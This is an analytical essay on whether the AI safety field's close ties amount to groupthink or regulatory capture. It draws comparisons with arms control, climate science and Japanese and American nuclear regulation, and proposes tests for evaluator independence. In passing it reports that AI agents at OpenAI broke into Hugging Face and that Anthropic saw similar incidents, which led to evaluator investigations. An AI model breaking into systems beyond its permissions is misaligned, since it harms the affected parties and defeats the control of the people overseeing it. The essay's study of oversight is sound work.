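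Bengio had read the case for worrying about AI several years before ChatGPT, in a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and hadn't taken it very seriously. He changed his mind when ChatGPT surprised him, and the arguments he had read gave him a way to interpret it. Both influence and evidence seem to have been necessary, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Bengio has since joined the network in a sense, because Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy helped to fund LawZero, the safety research organisation he started in 2025. That money arrived two years after he changed his mind, so it can't have caused the change. He also didn't need it, since he is one of the most cited scientists in the world.

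Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and has seen the same evidence, but he finds the fear of extinction absurd, so evidence alone presumably doesn't settle the question. The three also know one another well, which suggests that friendship doesn't reliably spread beliefs about AI either.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 prompted an argument about where his beliefs came from. Huamani (2026) reports that Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies and their competitors of developing AI irresponsibly. Many people took him for an engineer who had looked closely at his own work and become frightened.

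In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, argues that this gets the order wrong. He calls Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" who went into the industry to change it from inside and then chose his moment to speak. He points out that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in technology and politics, which had reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, Coxon got a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip", because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

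The broad claim that Coxon knew about these ideas before he worked at a lab is right. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal profile, reports that he came across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. OpenAI's GPT-3 model impressed him in 2020, as he was finishing his mathematics degree at Cambridge. He then spent time among London's rationalists, a community that overlaps with effective altruism, and joined OpenAI in 2023.

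This order of events undercuts the use of Coxon as proof that working at a lab turns open-minded engineers into doomers. But it doesn't show that the network's money produced his beliefs. If the scholarship was real, it came years after he read Bostrom, so the donors may well have been funding someone who already agreed with them. Bostrom's book did influence him, but so did GPT-3, which OpenAI did not release to frighten people.

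Goertzel's account also fits poorly with what Coxon did between 2023 and 2026. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, which is an odd job for someone trying to slow AI down. He noticed safety researchers leaving OpenAI but wasn't alarmed, because he assumed governments would step in if necessary. A belief he had held since school can't by itself explain why he resigned in September 2026.

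OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic had reported similar incidents, and METR's August report had convinced Coxon that the break-in was worse than he had realised. He raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to safety work, but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague who now works as an AI forecaster, encouraged him to resign during a walk around the Berkeley campus. Selection may therefore explain why Coxon was receptive, while the incidents may explain why he became more worried and Kokotajlo's influence may explain why he acted when he did.

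Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Giving up that much money is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but he could still be wrong, since people have given up far more for mistaken beliefs.

The agreement of Coxon's colleagues should count for less than it may seem. The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the risk that AI kills everyone at more than 10% over the next decade. Hubinger had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before Anthropic, so his worry wasn't new. Joe Benton had quit Anthropic's safety team with a similar warning in August, and he and Coxon had been on Britain's International Mathematical Olympiad team together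 as teenagers. If the correlation between Benton's and Coxon's errors were 0.5, their two warnings would count as about 1.3 independent ones.

The friendship between Coxon and Benton also began without a funder arranging it. Three of Coxon's Olympiad teammates went on to work at AI labs, presumably because the labs want people who are extremely good at mathematics. Coxon and Benton had been on the same path since school, though a critic who found them at the same company, giving similar warnings a few weeks apart, might suspect coordination.

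Goertzel has a fair complaint about how the story reached the public. Axios counted more than 115 million views of Coxon's post within about a day. Readers who think he was a neutral engineer will give his fear more weight than readers who know he read Bostrom as a teenager. But Coxon says he only repeated in public what researchers already say in private. That claim doesn't depend on when he became worried, and other employees can confirm or deny it.

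Coxon's case can't show how often labs hire people who are already worried and how often they make people worried. To find out, researchers would have to ask new employees what they think of the risk when they start and again a few years later, including those who have left. Some people probably arrive worried and gradually calm down, but that gives them no reason to resign, so they don't make the news.

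## Arms control, climate science and nuclear safety as comparisons

Critics have accused other small groups of experts of being too close to one another, or to the people they advised, and in some cases we now know who was right. Close ties existed both in the study of past climates, whose main claims held up, and in Japan's regulation of nuclear power, which failed badly. Close ties in AI safety are therefore little evidence of whether its warnings are sound. Three famous cases can show which ties caused harm and how people found out, but not how often close-knit fields go wrong.

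### What makes experts an epistemic community

Political scientists call such groups epistemic communities, a term that Peter Haas did most to establish. In *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening article of a special issue of the journal International Organization, he defined one as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. Members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

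1. Values that give them a reason to act.
2. Causal beliefs about what produces the problem, and therefore about what a policy would do.
3. Tests of validity, meaning agreed ways to decide whether a claim in their field is true.
4. A policy aim, which they presumably pursue because they think it will make people better off.

Haas used the first two to separate epistemic communities from other groups that try to influence policy.

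| | Members share causal beliefs | Members don't share causal beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members share values | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| Members don't share values | Disciplines and professions | Legislators and government agencies |

Economists as a whole are a profession, for example, while Keynesians who promote a particular set of policies can be an epistemic community.

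Governments turn to these experts when they face a problem they don't understand, often after a shock. Haas recognized that some officials want to learn, while others want support for a policy they have already chosen, or someone to blame if it fails.

Haas thought that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would keep lobbying. But he also observed that members' friendships and shared institutions support them when their views are unpopular and discourage them from recanting later. Much of the uniformity charge depends on which of these tendencies is stronger in AI safety. Friendships that supported people who worried about AI in 2005, when most academics thought the subject odd, could now make it awkward for them to change their minds.

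Mai'a Cross revised the theory in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013). She judges a community's degree of cohesion by how its members are selected and trained, how often they meet, what professional norms they share and whether they have a common culture. She expects the most cohesive communities to have the most influence, partly because experts seem more legitimate when they agree. AI safety would score fairly high, since it has fellowships, shared offices and forums, and many of its members share the culture of effective altruism. But Cross's hypothesis is about influence, and a cohesive group can persuade a government whether or not it is right.

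AI safety meets Haas's four marks unevenly. Its members largely share the value of preventing a catastrophe. They share some causal beliefs, such as that a very capable AI might escape human control, but disagree widely about how likely this is. On policy, some want a halt and others want better testing. The field falls shortest on shared tests of validity, because some members trust experiments, others trust forecasts or philosophical arguments, and outsiders have checked few of the results. If the field is held together mostly by shared values, it would count as a social movement by Haas's criteria.

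Haydn Belfield applied the theory to AI in *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020). He worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded, so he was partly describing his own colleagues. But his "AI community" was much wider than AI safety, and included campaigners against autonomous weapons and the 3,000 Google employees who signed a letter against a military contract in 2018.

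Belfield took from Cross five conditions under which experts tend to persuade governments. The issue should be uncertain and prominent, and the experts should have access to decision-makers. They should have respected data and aims that fit existing institutions, and get involved early, while the debate is still technical. They should also be more credible and united than their opponents. Belfield thought the AI community met all five conditions fairly well, but he expected the subject to become more political and wasn't sure the community would stay united. Both doubts look justified now that a memo attacking effective altruists has circulated in the White House and AI safety groups have split over whether to ask for a pause.

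### Arms control

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, a small group of Americans worked out the theory of nuclear arms control. Many were economists at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, or scientists at Harvard and MIT. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces how the American government adopted their ideas, how these spread to the Soviet Union, and how both countries built them into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

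The group's most surprising idea was that missile defences could make nuclear war more likely. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. The remaining 100 could still devastate the attacker, so neither attacks. If one country learns to shoot down 100 missiles, it can attack without fearing retaliation. The other country knows this and may decide in a crisis to fire first, before it loses its missiles. The treaty therefore limited each side to two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors apiece.

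The group was at least as close-knit as AI safety is now. Many of its scientists had worked together in wartime laboratories, and Adler notes that this background still seemed to help people become scientific advisers decades later. President Eisenhower's first science advisory committee had only 18 members.

The group was also very close to the defence establishment. The Air Force paid for most of RAND's work, and Cross notes that the government had initially selected Adler's community. If officials choose which experts to listen to, an idea can win because it suits the officials. Donors can have the same kind of selection effect on AI safety.

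Adler lists several books from the 1960s that attacked the strategists. Ralph Lapp called scientific advisers a "new priesthood" in the title of his book, and Irving Horowitz called the strategists "civilian militarists" in his. Most senior officers found the theories odd, because they seemed to imply that America should perhaps not aim at Soviet forces. Like AI safety today, the strategists were accused both of serving the powerful institutions around them and of getting in their way.

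Members of the arms control community were close to the military but still reached unwelcome conclusions. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, was staff director of a 1957 government study of how to protect Americans from nuclear attack. The study convinced him that no defence effort could prevent enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union tried to match it. Members also disagreed with each other. Albert Wohlstetter, whose work at RAND on the vulnerability of American bombers had helped to start the field, publicly supported missile defences in 1969. Adler describes the community as several factions with some common ground, which suggests that experts can change policy together without agreeing on everything. The disagreements within AI safety over a pause therefore don't show that it lacks influence as a group.

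The treaty doesn't prove that the theory was right. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty succeeded because its supporters made it appeal at once to people who wanted disarmament, people who wanted stability and people who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. On that account, the experts' reasoning was only one of several causes of the treaty. According to the historian James Cameron, Thomas Schelling, the group's leading theorist, wrote in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

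There was no nuclear war before the treaty, during it or in the years after it ended, and nobody can rerun the Cold War without it. Whether the treaty helped prevent a war was never really settled, which makes arms control the closest precedent for the argument about extinction from AI. If AI causes no catastrophe in the next thirty years, the field's members could say that their precautions worked, and their critics could say that there was never much danger.

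People close to the arms control community helped with Adler's history of it. A Harvard research centre founded by Paul Doty, a chemist and arms control veteran, helped to pay for the study, and Adler thanks Schelling for his comments. An EA Forum post, also titled *The emergence of cooperation*, recommends the study and describes the arms controllers as similar in many ways to effective altruists. The post presents their story as encouraging evidence that experts can influence powerful institutions, but someone making the coordination charge could cite the same story as a warning.

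### Climate science

In 1998 and 1999, Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published estimates of temperatures over the past several centuries. They used "proxies", natural records that vary with temperature, such as tree rings, ice cores and corals. Their graph was fairly flat for centuries and then rose steeply, so people called it the hockey stick. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave it a prominent place in its 2001 report.

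Joe Barton, a Texas Republican who chaired the House energy committee, wanted to know whether critics of the "hockey stick" climate graph were right. His staff turned to Edward Wegman, a statistician, who recruited two colleagues and worked without pay. *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the 'Hockey Stick' Global Climate Reconstruction* (Wegman, Scott and Said, 2006) criticized both the graph's statistics and its authors' social ties.

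The statistical criticism was good. Mann's team had measured each proxy against its average for the twentieth century rather than the whole period, which gave extra weight to any series that changed sharply at the end. Wegman's team tested the procedure in a way that anyone with the right training could repeat. They ran it on 70 artificial series, 69 of them random noise, and it picked out the shape of the seventieth.

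The social criticism was that palaeoclimate researchers, who study past climates, were so closely connected that they might be reviewing each other's papers too kindly. Wegman's team drew a network of Mann and 42 of his co-authors and found that he was at the centre. Crooked Timber's *Adventures in social network analysis* (2011) points out that this main result was guaranteed, because the team had started with Mann and included only people who had written papers with him. Even if none of the 42 had ever written with another, everyone in the network would have been within two steps of everyone else through Mann.

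The team also drew a fairer network, of the 75 people who had published most often on the subject. Several of them had no direct tie to Mann, and one group of five had no ties to anyone else in the network. That counts against the claim that the field was a single circle, but the report's summary gave the figure for Mann's co-authors.

The report called these groups "cliques", and the word was itself damaging. In network analysis, a clique is any set of people who are all tied to one another, so five people who write one paper together form a clique. Wegman explained this to Congress in *Response of Dr. Edward Wegman to Questions* and said that the word didn't have its everyday meaning. He also conceded that he couldn't show that members of a clique had reviewed one another's work, because peer review is usually anonymous. He relied instead on his intuition from 38 years as a statistician,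 and he had spoken to nobody in palaeoclimate research.

Wegman offered his own career as a comparison. He had 101 co-authors, most of them younger than him, and few of them had written with one another. In 2007, he and three colleagues published a paper that developed this contrast and concluded that Mann's style of collaboration could lead to abuse of peer review. The journal accepted the paper six days after submission and retracted it in 2011 because it contained other people's writing without proper attribution.

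A commentary from the Grantham Research Institute at LSE concluded that the retraction had "fatally undermined" the credibility of the 2006 report. That goes too far, since copied passages don't make a network analysis wrong, let alone a separate statistical argument. Kathleen Carley, a social network expert quoted in the commentary, made a better objection when she said that the paper gave no data to support its claim about peer review. Critics who map the ties around AI safety face the same objection when they infer misconduct from those ties.

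Wegman's team made its best point about independence by examining data instead of people. It found that most of twelve major temperature reconstructions reused many of the same proxies, so their agreement counted for less than agreement among twelve separate results would have. Researchers who use the same faulty tree rings will make the same mistake even if they have never met, and friends may avoid it by using different evidence.

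Different evidence largely settled the matter. A National Research Council panel reviewed tree rings and other signs of past temperatures, such as boreholes and retreating glaciers. According to the National Academies' *'High Confidence' That Planet Is Warmest in 400 Years* (2006), the panel was highly confident that recent decades were the warmest in four centuries, but less confident about the years from 900 to 1600. It accepted the criticism of Mann's statistics but thought the error made little difference to the result. Later teams used many more records and several statistical methods, and found the same modern rise. Richard Muller, a physicist who had criticised the hockey stick, re-examined the thermometer record in a project partly funded by a Charles Koch foundation, and confirmed in 2011 that the world was warming.

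The equivalent question for AI safety is how many of its findings rest on the same data, which matters more than how many of the researchers are friends. METR and Redwood are separate organisations, but their joint report on the Hugging Face break-in used transcripts that OpenAI had supplied to both. If the transcripts were unrepresentative, having a second organisation analyse them wouldn't have helped much.

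The IPCC did tighten its rules, though mainly for other reasons. After one of its reports wrongly stated that the Himalayan glaciers would melt by 2035, a council of the world's science academies recommended several reforms in 2010. IPCC (2011) quotes the council's call for a "rigorous conflict of interest policy" covering everyone directly involved in the reports, from the chair to the technical staff. The panel approved a policy in November 2011 and has amended it three times. IPCC (2024) is the latest version.

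The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from a strong opinion. Someone who firmly believes a view but has nothing personal to gain from it doesn't have a conflict. The IPCC deals with strong opinions by choosing teams with a range of views. AI safety organisations would need both kinds of rule, because an evaluator could exclude everyone who owns shares in a lab and still send a team whose members all learned about AI from the same forum.

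One of Wegman's main recommendations was that the people who write IPCC assessments should not be the people who wrote the research. The IPCC didn't adopt it, and its authors still assess literature that includes their own papers. In a small specialty, a strict ban would exclude many of the people best able to spot errors.

### Nuclear safety

Japan's nuclear industry also had close ties with the government and its regulators, and those ties contributed to a disaster. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which could demand documents and interviewed more than 1,100 people. In its 2012 report, the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

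The commission concluded that TEPCO had in effect captured its regulator. The agency that inspected nuclear plants belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and retired officials often took jobs with the companies they had overseen. The companies also knew far more about the plants than the inspectors did. Regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could cut off all power at Fukushima, yet the plant remained unprepared. In the early 1990s, a different government commission had asked power companies to help explain why plants needn't prepare for a long blackout.

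For years, critics had spoken of a "nuclear village" of officials, companies and friendly academics. Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a seismologist, warned in 1997 that an earthquake could cause a nuclear disaster, and in 2006 he resigned from a government panel because he thought its new earthquake guidelines were too weak. He later sat on the parliamentary commission, whose findings rested on documents and public testimony that other people could check. This matters because one could object that he was judging a case he had helped to bring.

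The American nuclear industry is just as close-knit, and its ties seem to have helped. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The companies fund INPO, its inspection teams include engineers on loan from other plants, and it keeps its reports confidential. This arrangement appears less independent than anything METR has agreed to.

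INPO works because an accident at any nuclear plant could turn the public against all of them, which gives every company a reason to want the others strictly inspected. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. INPO grades each plant, and chief executives learn the grades in front of their peers. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs. In 1988, after operators had slept on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's president sent the owner's board a scathing report on its managers, and several top executives soon left.

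Emergency shutdowns at American plants became much rarer during the 1980s and 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, tightened its rules over the same period, so it is hard to say how much. INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of a reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the commission had noticed.

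The two countries differed more in whom the ties connected than in how many ties there were. In America, the closest ties connected companies that would suffer from each other's mistakes, and a separate regulator could close a plant, as it had closed Peach Bottom in 1987. In Japan, the closest ties connected the companies to the people who were supposed to overrule them. Japan had an industry body for peer reviews from 2005, but no strong regulator to back it up.

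AI companies already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and they depend on each other's safety to some extent, since a disaster at one lab could bring strict rules for all. But most American power companies in 1979 were regional monopolies and lost nothing by telling a distant company how to run a reactor safely, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. Anthropic cited this competition when it redacted METR's evidence on how fast the company's research was going.

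### Measurements, money and employers

AI safety differs from these fields in ways that mostly make its ties more worrying. It has fewer settled measurements than climate science or nuclear engineering, so conflicts of interest matter more. Muller could check the climate researchers' work against a thermometer record that everyone accepted, and INPO could count emergency shutdowns. METR could give only a rough estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and outsiders had little way to check it.

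More of the money in AI safety is also private, and public money gives outsiders more ways to ask questions. Barton's committee demanded that Mann disclose all his sources of funding and the computer code behind his results, among other things. Many scientists considered this harassment, and it may have been, but much of the information came out. Nobody routinely puts such questions to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the field's largest donors. Public money doesn't guarantee independence, though, since the Air Force had obvious interests in what RAND concluded about bombers.

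The biggest difference is that many of the experts work for the companies whose products worry them. Belfield observed that almost everyone in his AI community was an employee, and he thought that this gave them power. Good AI researchers were hard to replace, and after thousands of employees objected, Google's managers announced in 2018 that they wouldn't renew the military contract. This influence depends on the employees' ability to leave and not on whether they are right, so it differs from the kind that Haas described. Employees who leave also lose their access to the evidence.

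Climate science offers one close parallel. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Exxon's own climate researchers predicted global warming about as accurately as academic scientists did. The company then spent much of the next two decades publicly emphasising how uncertain the science was. Working for an oil company hadn't distorted the researchers' forecasts, but the company decided what to tell the public.

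## Criteria that separate a close expert field from groupthink or capture

The definitions of groupthink and capture both require more than close ties, and nobody has shown that AI safety as a whole meets either one. But a field can meet neither definition and still give outsiders little reason to trust it. Of seven tests of whether a close-knit field deserves trust, AI safety clearly passes one and clearly fails two.

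### Groupthink

The American psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory of groupthink in 1971 to explain how intelligent advisers could reach disastrous decisions together. One of his main examples was President Kennedy's decision to back the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He contrasted it with Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, which he thought was a model of careful decision-making. Many of the same people advised Kennedy both times, so their closeness can't by itself have caused the failure.

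Janis thought that groupthink happened only in cohesive groups, but that most of the damage came from how a group worked. It might be cut off from outsiders, or have a leader who pushes a favourite plan. It might have no methodical way of comparing options, or consist of people with the same background and ideology. Stress makes things worse, especially when members see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's. A group in this state has eight symptoms:

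- Members feel invulnerable.
- They explain away warnings.
- They take their own morality for granted.
- They hold crude stereotypes of their opponents.
- They put pressure on anyone who dissents.
- They keep their own doubts to themselves.
- They believe that everyone agrees.
- Some of them, whom Janis called "mindguards", keep unwelcome information from the rest.

The group then considers few options, ignores new evidence about the risks of its choice and makes no plans for failure. A few of these signs alone do not prove groupthink. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, quotes Janis's rule that practically all the symptoms must be present, along with the conditions that produce them and the poor decision-making that follows.

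AI safety fits this description poorly. The field is cohesive, many of its members have similar backgrounds, and some reportedly keep quiet for fear of losing grants. But people who think AI may kill them don't feel invulnerable, and people who argue in public about whether to pause AI can't believe that everyone agrees. Janis was also writing about small groups making urgent decisions, while AI safety has a thousand or more people in a hundred organisations. His theory would apply better to a lab's executives deciding whether to start a training run while a rival is catching up.

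The theory also has a mixed record. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions in a role-playing experiment on group decisions. Aldag reports that only two came out as predicted and seven went significantly the opposite way. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables.

Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, is more favourable. One of the studies he reviews scored 19 international crises for signs of poor decision-making and found that American decisions with more of these signs tended to turn out worse for the United States. This supports one link in the theory, though historians know how a crisis ended and may describe the deliberations more harshly if it ended badly.

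The claim that friendship causes groupthink is among the worst-supported parts of the theory. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues compared ten historical cases and found that faults in a group's structure and procedures predicted groupthink, while cohesion hardly mattered. According to Aldag, another study found that members of cohesive groups censored themselves less and dissented more, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with friends. A 1984 paper, also titled *Groupthink*, reported an experiment in which moderately cohesive groups made the best decisions. Highly cohesive groups tended to make the worst ones, but only if they lacked good procedures.

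The jury that acquitted the carmaker John DeLorean in 1984 met five of the conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms. The researchers who studied the case credited the jury's methodical way of working. If they were right, a critic could learn more about groupthink at Coefficient Giving from how its grantmakers compare proposals than from who lives with whom.

### Capture

An industry captures regulation when it repeatedly and deliberately pushes the rules, or their enforcement, away from the public interest and toward its own. This is roughly the definition that Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, propose. They focus on industries, but accept that unions or activists could capture a regulator too. Anyone who alleges capture should be able to show three things:

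1. What the public interest requires, in terms specific enough that someone could prove them wrong.
2. That policy moved away from it and toward the special interest.
3. That the special interest meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Carpenter and Moss complain that people often infer capture from a plausible motive alone. A motive is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that capture occurred. They give the example of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created a federal railroad regulator. Olney predicted that the regulator would come to see things as the railroads did. Scholars have often cited his letter as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one interested lawyer expected.

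The standard is demanding. Carpenter and Moss think the closest case is probably the American airline regulator, which decided what companies could enter the market before Congress abolished it. Even there, they find the proof incomplete. They accept that their approach may miss some real capture, so failing to prove capture in AI safety is only weak evidence that there is none.

Ties satisfy none of the three requirements. A marriage or a shared funder can supply a motive and a channel of influence, but it does not show what the public needed or which decision changed. Showing that someone benefits is not enough either. Licensing might well benefit Anthropic, but so might many rules that a disinterested legislator would write.

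Open Philanthropy deliberately paid for the Horizon fellowships in government, which meet part of the standard for capture. A critic would also have to name a decision that the fellows changed and explain why the change left the public worse off.

The standard works for evaluators such as METR, which aren't regulators, if we replace "regulation" with "evaluation". OpenAI's terms for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in come closest to meeting it. The public had an obvious interest in knowing whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and OpenAI's agreement with the investigators left that question out. But one investigation isn't a repeated pattern, and nobody has shown that the investigators planned a broader inquiry and narrowed it under pressure.

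Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the public benefits less from regulation than it should but is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced entirely. The investigation would be weak capture at worst, because the public learned a great deal about what OpenAI's agents had done. Critics who think that evaluations do more harm than good, by making dangerous work look responsible, are alleging something closer to strong capture. They would need evidence that reports like METR's actually led legislators or customers to relax.

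### When overseers come to think like the industry

A regulator can favour an industry without a bribe or job offer. Kwak (2014) calls this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. He argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social networks.

In one of the experiments he cites, officer trainees in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than other trainees, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. He also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff from the new American consumer finance agency. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied. The person worked for the agency that regulated the bank and, like many such staff, was probably based at the bank.

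Evaluators who work inside AI labs, as METR's did at Anthropic, face similar pressures. Higher pay and earlier access to the newest models give lab researchers status, and some of them are the evaluators' friends. Kwak notes that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010, so regulators and lobbyists were often the same people at different points in their careers. One could say much the same of evaluators and lab staff.

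But people's sympathies can also run against industry. Kwak suggests that people who join the Environmental Protection Agency probably expect to protect the environment from industry, and some critics accuse the agency of capture by environmental groups. Many AI evaluators chose the work because they feared what the labs were building. That fear may keep them from sharing the labs' outlook, but it could also make them too quick to find danger.

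Kwak doesn't claim that cultural capture always meets the strict definition of capture, and he thinks it will usually be impossible to prove. Bank regulators before the 2008 crisis had plausible reasons to think that deregulation would make credit cheaper, so they may have been persuaded by the arguments or by spending time with bankers. Kwak fully accepts this difficulty in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). In his earlier work, he replies that a government that guards only against material self-interest leaves every other kind of influence unchecked. This is a good reason to rotate evaluators and mix people from different backgrounds, but not to dismiss a particular report.

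### Seven tests

A healthy small field and a captured one would both have dense ties, so you can't tell them apart by counting ties. Climate science, nuclear power and drug trials suggest seven other criteria.

1. Outsiders can check the results. Open data and successful replications count in a field's favour. Findings that rest on evidence only insiders have seen count against it.
2. Members publicly contradict their funders and employers when it may cost them something. Criticism that puts a grant, a job or access at risk counts in the field's favour. If people criticise only their rivals, that counts against it.
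3. Critics can get money and jobs. It is a good sign if funders support people who reject the field's premises, and a bad one if dissenters can win support only by disputing details.
4. Members record their predictions and someone scores them. Vague forecasts, or failed ones that nobody mentions again, count against the field.
5. People disclose conflicts of interest and step aside. If they disclose a conflict and then do the work anyway, the field has met only half of this test.
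6. Beliefs move with the evidence. People should sometimes become less worried as well as more. It is a bad sign if they treat a model that behaves badly as proof of danger and a model that behaves well as proof that it is hiding something.
7. Nobody can silence a finding by withdrawing money or access. Several independent funders and a legal right to examine models would count in the field's favour. It counts against the field if one organisation can stop the work by saying no.

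| Test | AI safety | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders can check the results | Not met | Navaie's pilot found no outside verification in ten papers, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. |
| Members contradict funders and employers at a cost | Met | METR criticised Anthropic while relying on it for access, and Jacob Coxon gave up his shares by resigning. |
| Critics can get money and jobs | Partly met | Open Philanthropy paid for essays against its own views, but groups that want a halt have struggled to win its support. |
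| Someone scores the predictions | Partly met | The Forecasting Research Institute has scored short-term forecasts, but nobody can score forecasts of extinction in time to use the result. |
| Conflicts lead to recusal | Partly met | Disclosure is common, but METR's team at Anthropic included someone who had discussed a job there. |
| Beliefs move with the evidence | Unknown | No published study seems to have followed the field's members for several years. |
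| Nobody can silence a finding | Not met | Coefficient Giving directs about 70% of the philanthropic money, and labs can refuse access. |

AI safety passes the test of public contradiction, but that result can be challenged because people who drop a criticism to protect a grant leave no record of it. There is also better evidence of people contradicting labs than funders, though the former head of an AI policy group, who had needed the grantmakers' money, published a long attack on them. Even so, a thoroughly captured field should produce very little criticism that risks the critics' own jobs or access, and AI safety has produced a fair amount.

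Navaie also found that only one of the ten papers met a basic marker for transparency. Transparency matters here because governments may rely on the papers' findings to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

The two failures make each other worse. If outsiders could check METR's work on Anthropic, it would matter less that Anthropic can end METR's access, because readers could see whether METR had softened its report. If METR had a legal right to the evidence, readers could more easily trust its account of what Anthropic redacted.

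Before an experiment on whether models hide their aims, researchers could write down which results would make them less worried and by how much. This would take fairly little effort, and if a few dozen researchers did it for several years, we would learn whether such results ever reduced their worry.

### Which safeguards answer which charge

Disclosure mainly answers the coordination charge, because hidden influence works only if people don't know who is paying. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, nearly always with the amount. The listed amounts add up to about $50.1 million. Coefficient Giving supplied $47.8 million of that, or 96%, nearly half of it in a single grant in October 2026. Epoch AI also names the labs it has worked for, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not the value of the contracts. It invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor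 stocks, so it gains a little if the industry does well.

Few organisations in any field publish as much about themselves as Epoch AI. Before it takes on a partner, it also considers whether it will have full editorial independence. That is a useful rule for a contract, but it doesn't help if Epoch's main donor loses interest.

Refusing lab money, as METR does, answers only part of the dependence charge. Rules from financial auditing could address some of the rest. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods, public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and limits on selling other services to a company one audits. Under such limits, an organisation that built a test for a lab might not be allowed to audit that lab. Cooling-off periods would also need to cover people negotiating their next job, not only those who recently left one.

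A law could solve the access problem by giving a public body the right to choose an evaluator, send it to examine unreleased models, and decide which passages of its report to redact. Labs make most of these decisions now. Anthropic could still argue that publishing a detail would help its rivals, but the public body would judge whether that was true.

Labs could pay for all this through a pooled levy. Suppose five labs each paid $20 million a year into a common fund, and a public body used it to hire evaluators and assign them to labs. An evaluator who wrote a harsh report about one lab would lose nothing, because the lab couldn't withhold its share or hire someone gentler the next year.

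How evaluators are assigned to labs matters more than whether the labs' money is pooled. The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American bank regulator, got its funding from fees paid by the institutions it supervised, many of which could choose a different regulator. Kwak writes that it seemed to attract them by promising lax rules. It let one bank, IndyMac, backdate new capital to look stronger than it was. A levy that let each lab choose its own evaluator would give evaluators the same incentive to be lenient.

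None of these measures does much about the uniformity charge. Navaie's eight proposed norms are more relevant. Under them, researchers would commission at least one independent team to try to break the result behind any major safety claim, publish critiques alongside papers, report failed experiments and keep an up-to-date list of what they don't know. When Navaie scored eight existing papers against the norms, almost none had anything like this list.

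Navaie would also let researchers withhold material if they list it, explain why they are withholding it, describe how others might get access and say when they will reconsider. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have redacted METR's evidence, but it would have had to offer qualified outsiders some way to see it.

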